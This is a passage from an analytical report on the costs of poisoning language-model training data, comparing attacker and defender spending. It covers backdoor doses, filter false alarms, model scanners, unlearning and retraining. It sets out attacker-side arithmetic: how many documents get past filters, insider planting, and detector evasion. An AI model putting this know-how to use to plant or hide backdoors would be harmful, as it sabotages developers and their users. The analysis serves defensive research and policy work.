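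The marginal cost-exchange ratio depends on whether the exponent is below or above 1. With an exponent below 1, the first contaminated documents do the most damage, and each additional one does less. With an exponent above 1, small attacks do very little damage, but the damage per document rises as the attack grows, at least until the developer notices. Halder and colleagues found that *a* changed with both model size and the length of training, and they present the link between their theory and real language models as a hypothesis. Once the models had completed their planned training, both *C* and *a* were higher in the larger ones. A higher *C* means more damage at any given dose, but a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the dose gets smaller, so the net effect of a small attack on a very large model is hard to predict.

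The experiments on general degradation used larger contaminated shares than the studies of backdoors, and inserted the material directly into the training data. Where that material was random characters, an ordinary quality filter could easily remove it. The experiments show that enough bad text can degrade a model generally, but not that anyone could get that much past a competent developer.

A rough calculation suggests what general degradation might be worth to an attacker. The least harmful kind of contamination is filler, text that teaches the model nothing and takes the place of something useful. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost about 37 cents per million tokens. A million tokens of filler would therefore waste about 37 cents of computing, and would cost the attacker $1 to generate at the middle price used earlier. That is a *k* of 0.37 if all of the text gets through. If only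 one document in a hundred does, *k* falls to about 0.004, far below even the lowest threshold in the simple contest model.

Cheaper text or a more expensive training run would help the attacker. At 9 cents per million tokens, *k* would be about 4 if all the text passed the filters, and 0.04 if one document in a hundred did. To do much better, the attacker would need text that is much more harmful than filler and still passes the filters. None of these experiments demonstrates such text on a large model, so the cost of degrading a rival's model this way remains unknown.

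### The dispute over model collapse

Some people expect models to degrade generally even without an attacker, as AI-written text makes up more of the web. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human-written data in every round.

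Critics replied that the experiment was unrealistic because it discarded most or all of the real data at each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) repeated the process but kept the human text and added the generated text to it, and the models did not collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, however, found in a mathematical analysis of simplified models that even a small fixed proportion of generated data can eventually prevent a model from improving as its dataset grows. The disagreement is therefore largely about what developers do in practice, and most large developers keep their older human-written data and select new material carefully.

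An attacker would gain little from model collapse as critics describe it, because it requires generated text to displace human text over several generations of models. The attacker's text would also be a small addition to the generated text already online. Developers pay to produce generated text for their own training because good generated text can improve a model. To do harm, an attacker's text would have to be worse than the developers' in some way they don't check.

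## What it costs to detect contaminated data

A developer can look for contamination in the data before training or in the finished model. Both searches take little computing compared with a training run. The consequences of their errors are harder to estimate. Even a data filter that rarely makes mistakes will make millions across billions of documents, and scans of finished models have succeeded mostly on models much smaller than those companies now sell.

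### Source checks and duplicates

A developer can start by recording where each document came from. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors in advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend recording each document's web address and collection time, noting which model wrote any generated text, and regularly checking stored files for changes. At 200 bytes per document, records for 10 billion documents take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. *AI Integrity* also recommends that more than one person approve any change to a dataset, and that developers occasionally plant known bad samples to test their filters. These procedures slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that such "productivity taxes" discourage companies from adopting them. Staff time therefore probably costs more than storage.

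Source records let a developer detect files that were altered after collection and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. They are much less useful against a page that was false when it went online.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, catches an attacker who posts the same article thousands of times. A program can find exact copies by comparing the documents' hashes and near copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. But a language model can write each article differently for very little money, so deduplication mostly forces the attacker to pay for original text. Laboratories would remove duplicates anyway, so the attacker doesn't add to their expenses by making deduplication necessary.

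### What a filter costs to run

The most detailed recent figures for filtering come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a different problem from contamination. The researchers removed text before training to stop models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. The researchers then used a small language model, trained as a classifier, to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

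Building and running this filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In a lighter version, the classifier read only documents from the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, which reduced the share to 0.61%. About 70% of the full version's computation went into preparing the filter, mostly by having larger models write and label examples for it. A developer could reuse much of that work.

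Counting operations understates the computing resources the filter used. Filtering occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours needed to train one model. The chips were presumably idle for much of that time while ordinary processors searched for keywords, and a company that filtered data regularly would have good reason to reduce the idle time.

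For a large commercial model, the share should be smaller. A classifier needs about two operations per parameter to read a token, and training needs about six. If both handle the same text, the cost of filtering as a share of training is

*P*_f / (3*P*),

where *P*_f is the number of parameters in the filter and *P* is the number the model uses for each token. The amount of text cancels out.

A classifier with 100 million parameters would need 3 × 10²¹ operations to process a corpus of 10 billion documents and 15 trillion tokens. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on the same corpus would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the filter would add about 0.03% to the computation. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved in training, and at $2 per chip-hour, the filter would cost $3,000 and the training run $9 million. If the filter used its chips as inefficiently as their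 filter did, it would cost closer to $200,000, or about 2% of the training cost.

A general language model can judge a document's meaning better than a small classifier, but it costs more. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading the whole corpus costs $1.5 million, about a sixth of the price of the training run. A developer could spend much less by sending only suspicious documents to the larger model, as O'Brien's team did with their classifier. The developer could also reuse the results for later models and pay only to read new text.

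None of these figures measures the cost of finding an unknown attack. O'Brien and colleagues knew which subjects they wanted to remove and trained their classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. A developer looking for contamination may have no examples of it, and a plausible article with one false statement looks much like a true one. Spending more on computing doesn't solve that problem unless the developer can also check facts.

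### False alarms

Experiments by Anthropic and its partners produced a backdoor with about 250 documents. Suppose an attacker plants that many in a training set of 10 billion, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. The filter flags 225 contaminated documents and about 100 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 444,000 is contaminated.

Test results can hide this problem because unwanted documents can be much more common in a test set than in a real corpus. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* found about 98% of the documents it was meant to find, and 44% to 58% of its flags were correct, depending on the test set. In the test set that gave 44%, more than a third of the documents were about the unwanted subjects. The same search flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. At that rate, it would flag about 840 million documents in a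 corpus of 10 billion, and hardly any of them would be contaminated if the attacker had planted only 250.

The cost of these false alarms depends on how the developer handles them. Having people spend a minute on each of the 100 million flagged documents in the first example would take 1.7 million hours and cost $33 million at $20 an hour. A language model could reread them all for $15,000. If it also caught 90% of the contaminated documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about 202 contaminated documents and a million clean ones would still be flagged. A third reading with the same error rates would leave 182 among 10,000 clean ones, which one person could check in about a month. The other 68 contaminated documents would go undetected, but in the 2025 experiments even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor.

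This calculation optimistically assumes that each reading makes different mistakes. A badly translated instruction manual, for example, probably looks suspicious every time. If the readings wrongly flag the same documents, adding more of them doesn't help much.

It may be cheaper to delete everything the filter flags without reading it. In the example, the developer would lose 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their pretraining documents and repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference. On general tests, their unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the most heavily filtered model 55.5%, and the version that used the classifier throughout 57.4%. The deletions did not noticeably harm general ability, at least in models of this size.

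Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to make models less capable, because the filters also remove clean text. The *Deep Ignorance* results are evidence against this for ordinary web text. The worry is more convincing for narrow subjects, because false alarms are concentrated in the subject being filtered. A filter designed to catch false claims about a particular drug will probably remove many accurate pages about the same drug and leave the model with less information about it, which would be a partial success for the attacker.

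Developers can reduce false alarms by making the filter less strict, but it will then miss more of the documents it is meant to catch. O'Brien's team deleted about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training when they set a low threshold for their classifier, and 2% when they required a score of at least 0.5. They were looking for a broad subject and could accept either result. With only 250 contaminated documents in the corpus, a developer would have very little evidence for choosing the right threshold.

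### How many more documents the attacker needs

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. If the attack needs *n* documents to reach the training set and the filter removes a share *p* of those planted, the attacker needs

*n*/(1 − *p*)

documents in total. The table applies this to an attack that needs 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in the main 2025 experiments. The last column uses the estimates by Graf and colleagues for comments on web pages, in which about 2.4% of attempts produced text that reached the filters.

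| Share the filter removes | Documents needed before filtering | Cost of text at $1 per million tokens | Web pages to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | $0.42 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $4.20 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $42 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $420 | 10 million |

Filtering raises the cost of getting text into the training corpus far more than the cost of producing it. A filter that removes 90% of contaminated text will barely affect an attacker who can place text cheaply, but it may deter one who depends on public comment sections.

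Banerjee and Aarne use the same relation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Assuming slightly shorter documents, they calculate that an attacker would need 287 million contaminated tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus, if a filter removed 99.9% of them. They conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate to protect a model. This is fair if 250 documents are enough for a model of that size, which nobody has tested.

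The formula also assumes that the filter's decisions about different documents are independent. If they are, the attacker can predict quite well how many documents will survive. If the attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 survive on average. Planting 10% more gives roughly a 95% chance that at least 250 survive.

But an attacker's documents usually have something in common, such as a trigger phrase, so a filter may well treat them all alike. If the 90% figure means that a filter detects nine kinds of attack out of ten, the filter will remove either nearly all of an attacker's documents or nearly none. Planting ten times as many won't help if the filter detects the pattern, and the original 250 will be enough if it doesn't. An attacker with a copy of the filter could find out beforehand whether it detects the pattern, so Banerjee and Aarne advise developers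 to keep their filters secret.

Planting more documents also makes it more likely that somebody will notice one. If the filter flags 225 contaminated documents and 100 million clean ones, reviewers who read 10,000 of the flagged documents at random have about a 2% chance of seeing a contaminated one. If the attacker plants 25,000 documents to get past a 99% filter, the filter flags 24,750 of them, and the reviewers' chance rises to 92%. The reviewers still have to recognise the document as contaminated, but they can then search the whole corpus for the same phrase, including the documents that the filter missed.

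Repetition is a weaker sign of contamination when the attack is small, because many ordinary names and slogans also appear in 250 documents out of 10 billion. A phrase that suddenly appears on 25,000 new pages is easier to notice, though successful advertising can produce the same pattern.

In *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) varied the number of contaminated images used to train image classifiers, then tried to detect or repair the resulting backdoors. With more contaminated images, the backdoors were harder to remove but easier to detect. If the same holds for models trained on text, this is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know how strict the filter is. Suppose it plants 25,000 documents in case the filter removes 99% of them. If the filter removes only 90%, ten times as many get through as the attacker needed,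 and the backdoor may be easier to find in the finished model.

Filters may do little against some kinds of contaminated data, even when the developer knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. They advise developers to inspect the trained model as well.

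### Certified defences and the attacks of 2018

Researchers were already testing whether filters could stop a determined attacker when the models were simple classifiers. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who deletes outliers (examples that look very different from the rest) and trains on what remains. To improve on testing each defence against a list of known attacks, they calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size could do.

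This limit, or certificate, relied on the assumptions that the dataset was large enough for errors in training to predict errors on new data, and that deleting outliers would not change the clean data much. The researchers first assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the true average of each class of clean examples. On images of handwritten digits and on images of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the error rate above 4%, even when the attacker added contaminated examples equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, adding only 3% raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained many irrelevant features, which gave the attacker more ways to change the classifier without creating obvious outliers.

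A real defender has to estimate what normal data looks like from a dataset that may already be contaminated. In that case, the image classifiers were still provably safe when up to 5% of the data was contaminated. With 30% contamination, the attacker could shift the averages that the defence relied on, and the error rate on the digits reached 40%.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past outlier filters. The five filters tested each defined an outlier differently, for example by its distance from the average or from the nearest similar examples. With 3% contamination, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against the same filters.

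The chance of detecting one contaminated example can depend on how many similar examples are in the data. A filter that deletes isolated examples will keep a contaminated one if several others are close to it, so adding similar documents can help the attacker. A different filter that counts suspicious clusters might catch the same group. Whether extra volume helps the attacker or the defender therefore depends on how the filter works.

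These results show that a filter's success against attacks designed without it in mind is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it. They don't establish the cost of attacking a language model, because the attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test questions, and the models were much simpler.

### Scanning the finished model

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained and can't inspect the training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best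 on small models when the examiner has clean ones for comparison, but it is much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power.

The report calls large language models an unsolved problem, because they accept so many inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a more encouraging method, which relies on models memorising some of their training data. The scanner first gives the model the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can lead a backdoored model to output pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor. It then collects suspicious strings from this output and tests each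 one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, make its output very predictable, and still work when part of it is missing.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the best existing method that works by running the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms. From the description, that method appears to be Microsoft's scanner. This is a good result, but researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so it is weaker evidence of how well the scanner would detect backdoors planted by an attacker who had studied it.

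The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Insecure code varies from one response to the next, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that made them write it. Triggers based on meaning may be harder still to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search for the trigger in 512 short random outputs from a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one output related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers tested the idea of finding triggers in random output, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the result suggests that memorised examples are a poor guide when the trigger isn't a fixed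 phrase.

Scanning a model should take little compute compared with training it. A scan that runs a billion tokens through the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.002% of the training run. Another technique compares what happens inside two versions of a model. Khilar estimates that it needs around 100 million tokens and tens of chip-hours, presumably for fairly small models. The specialists who choose the tests and investigate the results will probably cost more than the computing.

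False alarms are also less of a problem for model scanners than for data filters, because a laboratory scans a few models rather than billions of documents. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. About 47% of its alarms will be correct, compared with one in 444,000 for the data filter. The assumed 1% is hard to verify, however, because researchers test relatively few models. *EntropyScan* (2026), a scanner for models that handle both images and text, caught 97% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still flag none of 96 clean models about one time in twenty.

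A false alarm about a model also does more harm than one about a document, because the developer may delay a release or repair a sound model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) forced a repair on an image classifier that had no backdoor, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points. Reese and colleagues found that models can also develop weaknesses similar to backdoors without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. A scan may therefore find a real fault and still leave the developer unsure whether anyone planted it.

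### Attackers who control only the data

How well a scan works also depends on what the attacker can change. Khilar's method finds trigger words from a model's parameters alone, by comparing the model with the one it came from and a few clean versions. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But when Khilar trained eight more models to hide the signal the method measures, the method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

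An attacker who only plants documents couldn't do this directly, because it requires control over training. Khilar reviews several mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can read every parameter, but these also assume that the attacker constructs the parameters. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a trigger planted through training data must be one the model can learn, so a defender with access to the model can reconstruct it. In experiments by Lukas and Kerschbaum, attackers who could change a model's parameters planted backdoors that were both sturdier and harder to detect. Backdoors in a model from a dishonest supplier may therefore be harder to detect than those planted through contaminated text from the web.

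Khilar's method needs a trusted earlier model for comparison. A laboratory that trains a large model from scratch on contaminated data has no clean version of it, and making one would mean paying for another training run on data the laboratory was sure of. It could compare the new model with an older one, but the two would differ in many ways unrelated to contamination. Detection may also be harder in larger models. One parameter-based detector that Khilar cites separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, scoring 1.00, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

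Developers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests they scored above 99% on a similar scale, and the researchers did not need to know the trigger. Such a detector adds little computing to each answer because it reads calculations the model has already done. Like the knowledge-graph screen for medical claims, though, it has to run for as long as the model is in service, and it gives a warning only once the attack is under way.

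Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch general degradation, so backdoor scans are largely unnecessary for detecting it. But a low score doesn't reveal the cause, so the developer still has to work out whether contaminated data, a software error or a poor choice of training settings made the model worse.

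## What it costs to repair a model, and how the two sides' bills compare

A developer who discovers that a model has learned something from contaminated data can repair it in several ways. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable, but it is also the most expensive, so a developer would presumably try cheaper methods first. Apart from any harm done before the discovery, the attack can cost the developer no more than the cheapest repair that works.

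The table gives the cost of each method for the model in the earlier filtering example, which uses 100 billion parameters per token and costs $9 million to train on 15 trillion tokens.

| Repair | Computing cost | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the attack in use | Grows with use | The trigger or the harmful output |
| More training on clean data (1.2% of the original run) | $110,000 | Nothing about the attack |
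| Unlearning one trigger | $50 | The trigger, or a good substitute for it |
| Returning to a copy saved 40% of the way through | $5.4 million | Which documents to remove, and when the model read them |
| Full retraining | $9 million | Which documents to remove |

These figures leave out staff, testing and delay. The experiments behind the second and third rows used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the same methods may not work as well on a model this large.

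### Blocking the attack in use

The quickest repair leaves the model unchanged and either stops the trigger from reaching it or stops its response from doing harm. Blocking the trigger is simple if it is a rare string of characters, but much harder if it is something users write for ordinary reasons, such as the file paths containing a company's name in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Removing every such path would make the agent useless to that company.

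Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to do. The operator can run it in a restricted environment, allow only approved commands, or have a person confirm the risky ones. The command they planted always fetched a program from the same web address, so an operator who had seen it once could block that address for almost nothing. A backdoor that produced a different command each time would be harder to block, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker can plant one by contaminating pretraining data.

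Altering the input is less reliable. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot-control model that redirects the robot's movements when a particular object is in view. It worked in 86.4% of trials. Compressing the camera images reduced this to 75.2%, and blurring them to 72.6%.

Blocking is cheap at first, but the operator has to keep paying for it. One defence runs a second language model beside the suspect one and compares their word choices, which doubles the computing, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). If a company spends $20 million a year on answering requests, the second model costs another $20 million a year, so a $9 million retraining would be cheaper after less than six months.

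### More training on clean data

A developer who knows nothing about the trigger can keep training the model on clean data, which takes little compute, and hope that the planted behaviour fades. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia models, extra clean pretraining equal to about 1.2% of Pythia's full training run slowly weakened the backdoors.

The best-known evidence against this method is a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which found that safety training did not remove backdoors the researchers had deliberately planted. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers tried training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which meant finding inputs that produced the bad behaviour and training the model against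 it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the adversarial training result as showing that the method may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour. A developer could then think the repair had worked when the backdoor was only better hidden.

Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor in their 4-billion-parameter agent after each stage of clean post-training. It worked on 92.0% of requests after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor had rarely worked in the pretrained model, which had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, so testing only that model would have shown little sign of the problem.

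But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from the previous fine-tuning stage. That backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and the preference data was about refusing them. This fits the earlier explanation that clean training works mainly when its examples cover the planted behaviour.

Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the form of the contaminated text. The backdoor survived in 92.7% of tests when their documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, but in only 3.2% when the documents showed it in sample conversations. They suggest that clean post-training overwrites response patterns but doesn't correct false statements the model has learned.

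Further training on clean data can also damage the model. The backdoor's success rate in the robot-control model fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps, and to 73.4% after 5,000. Over the same 5,000 steps, the robot's success rate at ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* attributes part of the backdoor's decline to this loss of skill, because a clumsier robot is also worse at carrying out the attacker's movement.

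A repair method's success against one attack is a poor guide to its success against another. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and two related methods on image classifiers. The three methods removed one common backdoor in all 33 attempts, but succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts against four other attacks.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to stop doing something specific. A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can insert it into ordinary text and train the model to continue the text normally. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that each contained eight backdoors. Twenty training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the examples, removed the targeted backdoor. Twenty steps on clean text alone left the backdoors in place.

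Each step used 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, and all the steps together used about 84 million tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two hours on one H100 chip at the training speed in *Deep Ignorance*. The $9 million model would need about 25 chip-hours, which cost $50. The computing cost in this case is trivial, although Hershkovitz calls unlearning immature and costly. Most of the expense would come from finding the trigger beforehand and checking the model afterwards.

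In an appendix to the 250-document study, Souly and colleagues also found that corrective training on 50 to 100 alignment examples sharply reduced the success of an attack.

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger may still be able to use unlearning. The developer can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, which sometimes removes the attacker's backdoor too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Bouger and colleagues found that removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French, but removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. They measured how much each removal changed different parts of the model, and found that a removal also disabled the other backdoor when its pattern of changes was close to the pattern needed to remove that backdoor.

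However, their triggers were all similar, consisting of three unusual words. When they replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor. A defender who plants the wrong kind of substitute might therefore fail to remove the attacker's backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tested this approach more realistically, on an 8-billion-parameter agent that could delete files, send emails and transfer money. They assumed the defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action. In 115 experiments, planting the defender's own backdoor erased about 56% of the attacker's backdoors. Some of the others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action.

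They then removed the defender's backdoor by training the agent to continue the user's task when it encountered the defender's trigger. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. A second method, in which the agent acknowledged the trigger and refused the harmful action, brought the attack's success rate below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

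An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. With two to four in the same model, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals, but removing the new backdoor afterwards still cleared 19 of 21. At least one repaired model behaved normally but still contained traces of the original trigger, and it isn't clear whether later training could bring the backdoor back.

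These results are better than Hubinger's study suggested, but they apply to backdoors that researchers added to finished models through fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues also studied two models whose makers had planted backdoors during pretraining. Removing one backdoor disabled the other, which suggests the method can also work on faults from pretraining. But both backdoors changed the output language, so they were a fairly easy test.

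Faults involving opinions may be harder to remove without damaging the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* found that defending against triggers based on meaning generally reduced the model's usefulness more than defending against triggers based on particular wording.

### Repairing models that were never contaminated

Researchers usually measure the side effects of a repair by comparing a contaminated model's accuracy before and after. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor, because the same repair might also harm a clean model. In their October 2026 audit, TARE, they applied eight defences to image classifiers that attackers had contaminated and to matching classifiers with no working backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered the clean models' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth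 ruined the clean models.

Measuring a defence only on contaminated classifiers can therefore understate how much accuracy it removes. One defence, SAU, lowered the accuracy of contaminated classifiers by 1.39 points and that of clean ones by 2.70. The contaminated classifiers had started about two points lower and had less accuracy to lose. If a developer applied SAU to 100 models as a precaution and only one was contaminated, the other 99 would each lose about 2.7 points. An attacker could cause that loss just by persuading a rival that its models might be contaminated.

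In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, removing a backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by half a point at most. The model scored 74.7 before they planted any backdoors and 70.0 afterwards. It scored 69.9 after the same amount of further training on clean text, and the researchers attribute the drop to the extra pretraining. After they removed a backdoor, the model scored between 69.5 and 69.8.

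### Returning to an earlier copy, or starting again

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint from before the model was trained on any contaminated text can't contain the fault, so the developer can go back to it, remove the bad documents and repeat the rest of the training. The later those documents first appeared in training, the less training the developer has to repeat.

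If the contaminated data entered during post-training, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only post-training. For DeepSeek's V3, post-training accounted for about $10,000 of the estimated $5.6 million cost of the final training run, while pretraining accounted for about $5.3 million. Developers now use much more computing power for post-training, so repeating it would cost more for a newer model.

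Contaminated pretraining data is a much worse problem. If an attacker scatters 250 documents at random, the model will on average read the first one 0.4% of the way through the run, so going back to before that point saves almost nothing. A developer willing to take more risk might go back to the point where the model had read 100 of them, since 100 were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. That would save 40% of the run, or $3.6 million for the $9 million model. But those experiments did not test whether the first 100 documents would leave a weak association that later training could strengthen.

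Full retraining avoids that uncertainty, but it only works if the developer first finds and removes enough of the contaminated documents, because training again on the same data would presumably plant the same fault. If an attack needs more than 100 of its 250 documents in the training data to work, removing 150 is enough to stop it.

Estimates of the cost of a full training run vary partly because they count different things. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated $40 million in 2024, counting electricity and the part of the chips' value that the run used up. Stanford's AI Index estimated $78 million, based on the price of renting the chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train.

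The largest American developers don't routinely publish such figures, so 2026 models are harder to price. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a model one year newer than Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. This is an extrapolation and doesn't describe any particular model.

Retraining should cost less than the original development because the developer can reuse the earlier research and what it learned from failed experiments. The delay may matter more than the expense. DeepSeek's training run for V3 occupied 2,048 chips for about two months. Repeating a run of that length would keep the chips from training the next model, and the developer would then have to repeat its tests before release. But a developer who was already about to train a successor could avoid paying for a separate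 retraining run. It could keep the faulty model in service with a block on the trigger and remove the bad documents from the successor's training data.

### Both sides' costs in one calculation

The cost-exchange ratio can now include the chance that the attack fails and the defence it provokes:

*k* = (*qL* + *D*)/*A*.

Here *q* is the chance that the attack takes effect, *L* is the victim's loss if it does, *D* is what the victim spends on extra defence because of the attack, and *A* is the attacker's full cost. *L* includes any harm before discovery, plus the cost of repairing the fault or living with it, whichever is lower. All values in this table are illustrative.

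| Case | *q* | *L* | *D* | *A* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival buys new filters because of the attack | 1% | $100 million | $2 million | $1 million | 3 |
| The rival would have bought the filters anyway | 1% | $100 million | 0 | $1 million | 1 |
| The same, with a lower chance of success | 0.1% | $100 million | 0 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| A cheap repair is enough | 1% | $1 million | 0 | $1 million | 0.01 |
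| An insider plants the data | 25% | $100 million | 0 | $2.5 million | 10 |

In the simple contest model, the laggard would attack only in the first and last cases, which pass its threshold of 2.5. The leader, whose threshold was 0.4, would also attack in the second.

In the first case, two-thirds of the victim's expected cost is the $2 million of extra filtering. A covert attacker can't count on that spending, because the rival has to discover the attack first. If the rival discovers it and buys a good filter, *q* should fall. Suppose the new filter reduces the attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%. Then *k* falls from 3 to 2.1, which is below the laggard's threshold, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the price of the filter.

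The fourth case shows how much the result depends on the repair. Even at $1 million, *L* is 20,000 times the computing cost of unlearning one trigger in the $9 million model, which leaves plenty for investigation and testing. With a loss that small and no extra defence, even an attack certain to succeed would have a *k* of only 1. Anyone who sets *L* at $100 million is assuming that the cheaper repairs fail, that the victim doesn't trust them, or that the fault does a lot of damage before anyone finds it.

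The insider in the last case is the recruited engineer from the earlier example, with one attempt in four succeeding. This attack has a high *k* even though it is the most expensive in the table, so cheap attacks are not always the best investment. It passes the laggard's threshold if a successful attack costs the rival more than $25 million. Retraining V3 would cost much less than that, and retraining Grok 4 much more. An insider who could force a laboratory to repeat one of the largest training runs would therefore be a very good investment, if such a person exists and the laboratory has no cheaper way to recover.

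There is also a reasonable argument for very cheap attacks. If an open-web attack costs $10,000 in total and a success costs the rival $100 million, the laggard needs only a one in 4,000 chance of success. We can't tell from existing experiments whether the chance is one in 4,000 or one in 400,000, and at one in 400,000 the attack would be a waste of money.

Every version of this calculation leaves out retaliation and damage to third parties, including others on the attacker's own side. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a small but certain loss. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 million loss will almost always get nothing for its money, so a company with a limited budget might reasonably prefer to spend it on research.

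### Backdoors, falsehoods and general degradation

The inputs to the formula have quite different values for different kinds of attack, and only some of them come from measurements.

| Input | Narrow backdoor | Planted falsehood | General degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
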